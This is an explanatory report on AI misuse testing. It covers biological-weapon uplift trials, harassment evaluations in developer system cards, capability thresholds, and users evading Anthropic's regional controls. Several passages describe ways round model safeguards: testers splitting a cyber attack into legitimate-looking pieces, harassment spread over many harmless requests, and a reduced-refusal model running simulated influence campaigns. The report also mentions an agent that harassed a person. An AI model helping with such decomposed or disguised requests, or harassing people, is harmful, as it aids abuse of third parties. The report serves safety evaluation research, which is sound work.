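Anthropic could not determine whether anyone intended harm, and explicitly does not claim that anyone did. Biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm. A grant application to study how a virus causes disease might lead to a vaccine, a weapon or neither. A researcher may not know what the work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research and would have honestly denied working on weapons if asked.

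Anthropic therefore relied partly on circumstances, such as military connections, hidden identities and attempts to get around its controls. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to disguise their location to use Claude for any purpose, and a scientist might keep a report vague to protect unpublished work. Several suspicious signs together are still a good reason to investigate. Anthropic could ban the accounts without proving intent, because the users had broken its rules on where people may use its models.

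Anthropic thought the cases showed that institutions linked to states of concern were doing significant dual-use research and regularly evading its controls to use Claude for it. It did not consider them evidence that biological threats currently aided by Claude were imminent. Separately, it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with such institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

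Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the document before publication, called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (2026), quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". This is a fair objection, since outsiders cannot check work by unnamed people on unnamed substances. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its main recommendation, to offer advanced biological abilities only through programmes for vetted users. But it stressed that the threat was not imminent and that it had found no proof of intent, which a company trying to cause alarm would hardly have done.

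All five cases involved working scientists, so they do not show whether novices are also trying to use Claude to make known weapons. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so it may have left out clumsy requests that a filter blocked immediately.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics point out that biological attacks have been rare and have mostly killed few people. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post on the history of such attempts, describes how the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated food in ten restaurants in 1984. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, which suggests that even this attack took an expert.

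Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent several years in the early 1990s trying to make and use biological weapons. It had more resources than most attackers would have, including thousands of followers, a great deal of money and members with scientific training. As far as anyone knows, its biological weapons killed nobody. The cult used a chemical weapon in its most notorious attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

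According to CNAS, sceptics argue that making, storing and spreading a biological weapon is far more complicated than most people realise and can go wrong at many points. Much of the difficulty lies in hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If written instruction cannot replace that practice, a chatbot that answers every question correctly could still leave a novice unable to do the biological work.

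Specialists disagree about how much protection attackers' lack of skill offers. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), that the world relies too heavily on it. Brent and McKelvey go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), arguing that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. But neither argument can replace evidence of what novices manage to do in a laboratory with a model's help.

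When AI models fail to help novices in a laboratory trial, the result can be hard to interpret. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a 2025 trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices were not held back by lack of skill alone. Wrong advice is a much less lasting barrier than lack of skill, because newer models make fewer mistakes.

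Aum's failure raises the same question. A chatbot might have done little for its members if they lacked practical skill, but patient expert advice might have changed the result if they made mistakes they could not diagnose. In 2024, CNAS still judged AI's effect on biological risk to be marginal, but it singled out this kind of troubleshooting as a concern. Anthropic has since begun treating its strongest models as capable of helping with known weapons.

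The historical record is also too small to be very reassuring. Only a few groups have made serious attempts, and the public may not know about all of them. Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, told Congress in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving non-state attackers with large ambitions. Without more detail, nobody outside government can judge how close those attackers came.

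*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. They thought the main danger was AI lowering the barrier for less skilled attackers and states. The question combined the present with the near future, so the figure does not show how many thought the risk had already risen.

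## Testing a model for harassment before release

After listing the threats, a developer tests the model against them. For harassment, this mostly means asking the model for abusive material and counting how often it refuses. Counting refusals is quick and easy to repeat, but it does not measure uplift, which is how much more a harasser could do with the model than without it.

### What developers check

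Testing starts from a usage policy, which sets out what the developer allows people to do with its model. The policy has to separate abuse from requests that resemble it. A novelist may want a cruel letter for a villain to send, and a victim may paste in fifty threatening messages and ask for a summary to take to the police. Refusing these people is also a failure, so developers usually test the model on both harmful and harmless requests.

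Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, for harassment before release. It published the results in September 2026 in a system card, a public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The test used harmful and harmless requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. With no instructions beyond the request itself, the model avoided helping with 94.67% of the harmful requests and wrongly refused none of the harmless ones. On the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, it avoided helping with 99.53% of the harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

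Failures were about eleven times as common without the claude.ai instructions. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own instructions, so the model may fail more often for its customers. The percentages also combine all 16 areas, so a model could do well overall but badly on harassment.

Developers also test longer conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user with a goal and some tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The experts then read a selection of the results. They found that the new model sometimes helped before it knew what the user wanted, and sometimes gave in on something it had already refused. Without the claude.ai instructions, it did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance, the area closest to stalking. Anthropic had updated its tests for that area in June, when it released Claude Sonnet 5, to keep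 up with changing threats.

The most important harassment test for an image generator is probably whether it will undress someone in a photograph. Testers can use pictures of adults who have agreed to take part, or invented faces, and check whether the system refuses to sexualise them. Neither is a perfect substitute for a real victim. A system may treat a famous face differently from an unknown one, and a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has consented. Anthropic does not have to run this test on Claude, which produces only text. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.6, so someone who reads only the card for a company's main chatbot may miss these tests.

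### OpenAI's harassment scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a separate score for harassment. OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations in which its existing models had not responded well, and measured how often each model avoided giving an answer that OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-5.5 did so in 82.2% of the harassment cases. All four models compared scored lower on harassment than on any of the other eight categories.

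OpenAI chose hard cases and switched off the safeguards that surround GPT-5.5 in normal use, so the 18% figure is not the rate at which the model produces abuse in normal use. But a harasser can also choose hard cases and try more than once. If each attempt were independent, someone who made five requests of this difficulty would get at least one forbidden answer about 62% of the time.

In July, OpenAI merged its harassment and hate categories, saying that they overlapped. The table shows the scores before and after the change. Each score is the share of answers that did not break the rules.

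| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, April | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 | – |
| Hate, April | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | – |
| Hate and harassment merged, July | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The July figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). For the three oldest models, they are identical to the April scores for hate alone. If OpenAI had added the harassment cases, on which those models did worse, their scores should have fallen. OpenAI may have copied the old figures, or it may have kept few of the harassment cases when it merged the two categories. Either way, the table can't show whether GPT-5.6 handles harassment better than GPT-5.5 did.

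GPT-5.5's rise to a perfect score is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had already explained that the model's low hate score in April came from requests to translate hateful text, which the rules allow. A moderator needs such translations, but someone who wants to send the text might need them too. The graders had marked permitted answers as failures, which shows that a score depends on the grading as well as the model.

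OpenAI also estimates how often harassment occurs in ordinary use. It takes past conversations, has the new model write its own final reply to each, and labels the results with an automated system. In April it estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies might break the harassment policy. In July, using a changed method, it estimated 8.6 in every 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the two sets of estimates were not comparable, and when it ran both models through the new method, it found no statistically significant change in harassment.

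At the lower rate, a service that gave a billion replies a day would produce about 86,000 violations a day, before any filter outside the model caught them. The July estimate leaves out conversations with images, as well as conversations from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and a careful harasser could easily be one of those users.

### When each request looks harmless

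A test that scores each of a model's replies separately can miss harassment that is spread over many requests. Suppose someone wants to drive a former colleague out of her job and asks a chatbot to make a complaint about her sound more formal. The next day they ask for help with another complaint, and they continue until they have sent forty. Together the complaints are harassment, but each reply would pass the test because an honest person might make any one of the requests.

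Similarly, after ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the user behind it came back and asked about its wording. A refusal test would count ChatGPT's first answer as a success.

A harmful task can get past a model's safeguards if it is split into parts that each look legitimate, and the clearest measurements of this problem come from cyber security. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to help with attacks on software. Anthropic reports that the safeguards blocked requests that stated this aim. But in ten sessions the testers got help with separate pieces of work that each looked legitimate, and in four of those sessions they obtained a working attack with help from a weaker model. Harassment may be even harder to spot from its parts, because most of them are ordinary writing.

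Developers have begun to test whether a model notices a harmful purpose that emerges only over a whole conversation, but mostly in areas other than harassment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such conversations about self-harm and violence. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a new set of tests on influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. The simulated users ask for routine work, such as editing text or sorting posts, and reveal their purpose gradually. Some scenarios involve profiling dissidents and activists, which is close to what the Chinese campaigns did. Anthropic counts even partial help as a failure.

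Strict grading of this kind makes the test more realistic, but a model trained to do well on it may treat requests from people who edit political leaflets for a living as suspicious. Each test also covers only one conversation, so it would not detect the forty complaints if the user opened a new conversation for each. A developer can find that pattern only by looking across a user's whole account after release.

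### Agents and sustained abuse

Developers testing an agent need to know what it does as well as what it writes. *AgentHarm* (2024) is a public set of harmful tasks for agents, with harassment as one of its 11 categories. It measures whether an agent agrees to a task and whether it can still do the task competently, because bypassing a model's safeguards sometimes makes the model less capable. Leading models in 2024 often complied with harmful tasks even when no one tried to bypass their safeguards. *AgentHarm* also warns that a model that refuses a single harmful request may not keep refusing over many steps.

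More recent models refuse most such tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks in surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. It refused 96 of them (85.71%). Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, had refused 93.75%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. However, Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

Some researchers have studied abuse that models produce without being asked. In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), pairs of models played a prison guard and a prisoner, and an automated tool from OpenAI flagged harassment in their messages. Harassment appeared even when the researchers gave the characters no personality, and its overall level mostly followed the guard's behaviour. This may be relevant to the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, since its owner denied ordering the attack. But the experiment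 only had models playing roles with each other, so it can't show how often a working agent would harass a person.

The most thorough test of a sustained campaign was political. Anthropic told a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced refusals to run a campaign lasting several weeks on a simulated set of social networks. One scenario was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other was to inflame divisions within a country. The simulation banned accounts and limited posting, as real platforms do. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the model's median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. The ordinary version of Mythos 5.1 refused to take part.

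A model that can sustain such a campaign could probably sustain one against an individual too. But the scores do not measure how much the campaign would affect real people, because Claude models played the audience. They also compare models with each other rather than measuring uplift.

### Why harassment has no threshold

The main developers have set capability thresholds for biological weapons but not for harassment. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's of August 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI.

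OpenAI used to track persuasion as well, which is somewhat closer to harassment. It dropped that category in April 2025 and said it would rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing it must assess. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

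Anthropic now has two capability levels for harassment. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the groundwork for a campaign that would normally need several skilled groups. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also gain people's trust and change their beliefs over time without their noticing. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1's result on the second level inconclusive, partly because the model scored near the top of what the test could measure.

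None of these categories fits harassment well. They concern efforts to change what people believe or do, usually on a large scale or where the stakes are high. A harasser may only want to frighten the victim and not care what she believes. A threshold for manipulation could cover a campaign to swing an election but miss one that drives a single woman off the internet.

Developers have reasons to treat harassment differently from biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds only for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A single case of harassment rarely comes near that scale. Harassment also tends to become visible sooner than a biological attack, which gives a company time to change its rules, ban accounts and retrain the model.

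Critics object to how this approach ranks harms. In 2024, CDT, an American civil liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute, commented on the first draft of NIST's misuse guidance, which covered intimate images made without consent but set aside bias and discrimination. The two groups argued that this would give developers the message that they "should care less about misuse that disproportionately harms marginalized groups". Abuse through intimate images is hard to separate from discrimination because its victims are disproportionately women and LGBTQ+ people. A developer who ignores this may also build poor defences. The groups cite research showing that automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people, and they worry that tools for detecting abusive images could fail the same people.

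The critics are right that harm that reaches many people one at a time will never meet a threshold based on the size of a single event. The argument about remedies is also weaker than it looks, because even if a company withdraws a feature in an afternoon, strangers still have the pictures they saved. Enforcing a policy after release works only if the company is willing to enforce it, and xAI was slow to do so with Grok.

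The threshold for harassment can be of a different kind from the threshold for a pandemic. Abusive use of AI is already common, so a threshold based only on whether a model could help a harasser would cover almost every model and would not help to distinguish between them. It would be more useful to base the threshold on how much harassment one person can carry out with the model, for instance the point at which they can do the work of a team of fifty.

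The lack of a threshold also affects how much testing a developer does. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed set of attempts to get round its refusals on biology, violence and cyber attacks, but not harassment. The model resisted 98.2% of the attempts in the most severe biology group, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on one part of its automated search for weaknesses in the biological and cyber safeguards.

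### What an uplift test would compare

A proper test would randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as writing hostile messages to an invented person. One group would use the tools harassers already have, including older AI models, and the other would also have the new model. Testers would compare how long the work took, what it cost and how much usable material each group produced.

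Counting only the messages people write can overstate how much a model increases the harassment that reaches a victim. Suppose people without the model write 20 messages in an hour and people with it write 200, ten times as many. If the platform bans the accounts after 30 messages, the first group delivers 20 and the second 30, so the victim receives only one and a half times as many. The test should therefore realistically imitate the platform's defences, as Anthropic's political simulation did.

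The effect on the victim is the hardest part to measure. Adult volunteers could receive hostile messages for several days, free to stop at any time, and report how distressed they felt and whether they would have left the platform. They would know that nobody really hated them or knew where they lived, so the results would probably understate the harm. Testers can simulate thousands of victims without distressing anyone, but the simulated answers may not match how real people would feel. It would make sense to use simulation to measure the volume of harassment and a small group of volunteers to measure distress.

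CDT and Data & Society recommend that developers consult social scientists, advocacy groups and the people likely to be targets, starting at the planning stage. In a harassment test, former victims could point out effects that engineers might not think to measure. For example, three messages sent to a victim's employer may do more harm than three hundred sent only to the victim.

For image generators, testers could ask people with no editing skills to make a harmless but convincing fake picture of a consenting adult, with and without the new system, and have strangers judge whether each picture looks real. This would measure how much skill the system replaces, and nobody would have to make an abusive image. For agents, testers would also count how many fictional targets one person can pursue at once and how often that person has to step in.

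## Measuring how much AI helps people with biology

Researchers have run uplift tests for biology, in which some people work with AI and others work without it. Such tests are still mostly lacking for harassment. They are slow and expensive, so developers also rely on cheaper evidence. The cheapest test is a quiz for the model alone. In other tests, people write a plan, solve problems on a computer, or do real laboratory work, which comes closest to what an attacker would have to do. So far AI has helped people a great deal with plans and computer problems, but much less in the laboratory, if at all.

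### Quizzes for the model

A knowledge test compares a model's answers with those of human experts. One of the best known, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical problems in virus research. In the hardest version, a model must select every correct statement and no wrong ones, and experts average 22.1%. When Anthropic ran this version on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it found that even its previous model had beaten the experts, and it stopped treating the test as informative. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in 2026, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for that model.

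These tests were more useful when models did badly. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make one, so a low score was a good reason not to worry. A high score is harder to interpret, because making a virus takes practical skill as well as the knowledge needed to answer questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the results make AI-assisted weapons seem plausible but are not strong evidence that amateurs could make them.

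Some tests still show differences between models. The RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer reveal anything new, but that recent models have improved most on the difficult ones, which in theory matter more for real risks. Test makers are also moving towards messier material. Older tests used tidy charts chosen for scientific papers, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.

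Grading can also be unreliable. Anthropic gave Opus 4 a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and it beat experts on 17. Two earlier models had each beaten them on 18. People had graded the answers by hand and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable, so it did not conclude that its models were getting worse.

Another of Anthropic's tests, on unusual biological knowledge, shows why a score may overstate how much a model would help a beginner. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1, but its score rose to 0.81 when the graders counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because a beginner could also ask 30 times but would have no way to tell which answer was right.

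### Written plans

In a planning trial, people draft all or part of a plan for a biological attack, some with AI and some without, and experts grade the drafts. The work is done entirely on paper. RAND and OpenAI each published a planning trial in January 2024, and neither found a significant advantage for people with AI. RAND's participants used public models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The biologists with AI used a special research version that answered without refusing, while the students with AI used the ordinary version. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with AI scored 0.25 points higher, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

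Anthropic got a different result with newer models. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and wrote plans with far fewer critical failures. The trial was one reason Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

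People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, which is the figure usually quoted for this trial. That does not mean they were 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because a plan that earns 20 marks out of 100 and one that earns 50 may both contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt. The groups were also small, with eight to ten people in each, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no human uplift trial for any of the six other developers it compared that July. It listed none for OpenAI, presumably because OpenAI's 2024 trial concerned a much older model.

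Another weakness of planning trials is that participants can paste the model's answers into the plans they submit, so their grades partly measure how well the model writes plans.

Anthropic has repeated such trials with later models. In a virology planning trial in 2026, plans written with Claude Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 2* gives average scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The exact scores differ between published summaries, but all of them show a large advantage for people with AI. The plans were still poor in absolute terms, since an attacker would need a plan with no critical failures.

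### Problems on a computer

Much of modern biology happens on a computer, where scientists analyse genetic data, design experiments and work out why something failed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how well beginners could do such work with large language models (LLMs). They gave 57 people problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single longer task, either with AI or without.

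Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those in the AI condition could use several leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. The others could use internet search but not AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. A 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. A value of 1 would mean AI made no difference, and this whole interval is far above 1, so chance is a very poor explanation for the result.

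The figure of 4.16 is slightly misleading, though, because it is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% chance of a correct answer means odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which is a chance of about 18%. This fits the rise in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report, from about 5% to over 17%. People with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, but still got most of the answers wrong.

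Beginners using AI nevertheless beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for beginners without AI. This does not make them better virologists, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Many of the experts would presumably have scored higher with it.

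The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On a set of questions about molecular biology, people with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Some participants must have rejected correct answers or asked poor questions. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a user who trusted the model more would have scored higher. But it also suggests that the experiment mostly measured how well the models could answer the questions, since a person could do well by copying their answers.

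AI gave no advantage on the set where participants received the most important scientific paper at the start. Those with AI scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper spared participants the literature search that AI would otherwise have made easier. If so, some of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding the right source quickly, and someone who already had the source would gain less. But the evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set and the models sometimes refused to answer.

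According to the paper's fuller account, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication in their comments that they had difficulty getting sensitive information. The summary's wording is stronger, that these participants reported little difficulty. Someone who ran into a refusal but did not mention it would count as having had no trouble. The result still suggests that refusals were not a major obstacle for most people.

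### Small laboratory trials

A laboratory trial tests whether people can do the work, not just describe it. Running one is difficult because the task must be harmless, hard enough that some people fail, and easy enough that some succeed. If everyone succeeds without AI, AI cannot raise the success rate. If almost everyone fails, the few successes may be due to luck.

Anthropic's first test, in 2024, was too easy. Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that lack of practical skill might protect the public less than many experts believed, though eight people doing simple procedures are too little evidence to establish that.

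*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without.

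With only five people in each group, three successes with AI against one without it is not good evidence that AI helped. If AI had made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, a random split would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time.

The total number of successes after a second attempt is unclear. One more person succeeded in each group, which should make four with AI and two without, but the paper reports three without AI. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the results show what people could do with AI and occasional human advice.

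The researchers learned more from watching people work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found the video and speech distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The o1 model seemed to solve these problems, but some people complained that its long answers slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should record such details carefully instead of aiming for statistical significance, because trials of this kind will usually be too small to reach it.

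### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit research group, tried to run a large enough trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Each participant could work for up to 156 hours, over 39 four-hour sessions.

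The tasks used safe materials to simulate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. They had to work out what to do and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in. The models had no safety classifiers to block questions.

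The researchers registered the main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also blocked AI tools on the internet group's computers. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, paid for part of the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

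The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks tested more general skills. The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, as reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
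| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main measure. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close.

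### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, so the completion rate was 21% lower with AI.

That finding is unreliable because the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference (a ratio of 1), doubled the chance of success (2) or halved it (0.5). The data would fit true success rates of 6% in both groups, or of 4% without AI and 8% with it.

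If two more participants in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and newspapers could have reported that AI helped slightly. Two people might have failed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a contaminated dish or a missed bus.

The researchers had expected many more successes. When they chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 successes. The tasks turned out to be much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

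The trial provides evidence against a very large effect. If AI had made most beginners competent at building viruses, many more than four of the 77 would have finished. But a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need at least 500 people, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as for the main result, but this appears to be a coincidence, since the two intervals are for different quantities.) They also estimated about an 85% chance that AI helps at all.

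This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, because it draws on hundreds of attempts instead of nine successes. But the researchers chose the method after the trial, and the estimate applies to one typical task, so it does not mean that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to build a virus. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

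The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison leaves out people who dropped out, and the researchers made many comparisons, so one or two might look significant by chance.

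I would be wrong to read these steps as near misses by future weapon makers.

Someone who completes most of the steps has still not made a virus, but people who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had a year.

### Why the two 2026 studies differ

AI made beginners about three and a half times as accurate on tasks done on a computer. In the laboratory, the best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. Both studies tested people with little experience of biology and used much the same models from 2025, so better models do not explain the gap.

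The results differed partly because the studies defined success differently. In the computer study, a correct answer was enough, and the model could often supply it. In the laboratory study, participants had to turn an answer into a physical result, and one mistake could spoil several days of work. The laboratory study's main measure was also stricter, because participants who completed only two of the three core tasks counted as failures. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

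In the laboratory results, AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which depends on careful handling and observation. It did not help people complete the DNA task, which began with a problem they could solve entirely on a computer. These results do not fit neatly with the idea that AI helps with thinking but not with hands-on skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked into this by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle.

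But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Many of the others were bound to fail before they picked up any equipment, often after bad advice from a model.

The 41% does not show how many people would succeed with perfect advice, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful than the rest, and so better in the laboratory too. The internet group also completed the task slightly more often without AI advice.

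People who used the models seem to have been disappointed by the advice. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is hard to learn from text.

### How a trial can mislead

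A trial measures how much help its participants get from a model, which may be less than the model can give. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Some people hardly used AI. However, those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice might not have changed the result.

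An attacker would also work under different conditions. Participants could not study at home or ask other people for help, and the trial ended after eight weeks. A determined attacker could study at home, recruit a friend with laboratory experience and keep trying for years. But the participants had a working laboratory, materials and models without safety classifiers, and an attacker using a well-protected hosted model would start with none of these.

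The tasks also had to be harmless, which makes the results less certain. Active Site used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself and is generally simpler to make than influenza. The researchers also simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately, without using the product of one in the next. These choices probably made success more common than it would be in a real attempt. Their effect on the ratio between the groups is less clear, since AI might help more with a harder task or fail at it completely.

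The trials also provide little evidence about people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells, but almost all their participants were beginners, so the study could hardly have detected such an effect. No comparable laboratory trial of experienced biologists appears to have been published. Such a trial would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

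### Keeping up with new models

Companies release new models faster than anyone can test them in a laboratory. In an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the Active Site trial's authors recalls that companies released four leading models during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models that participants had mostly used were out of date.

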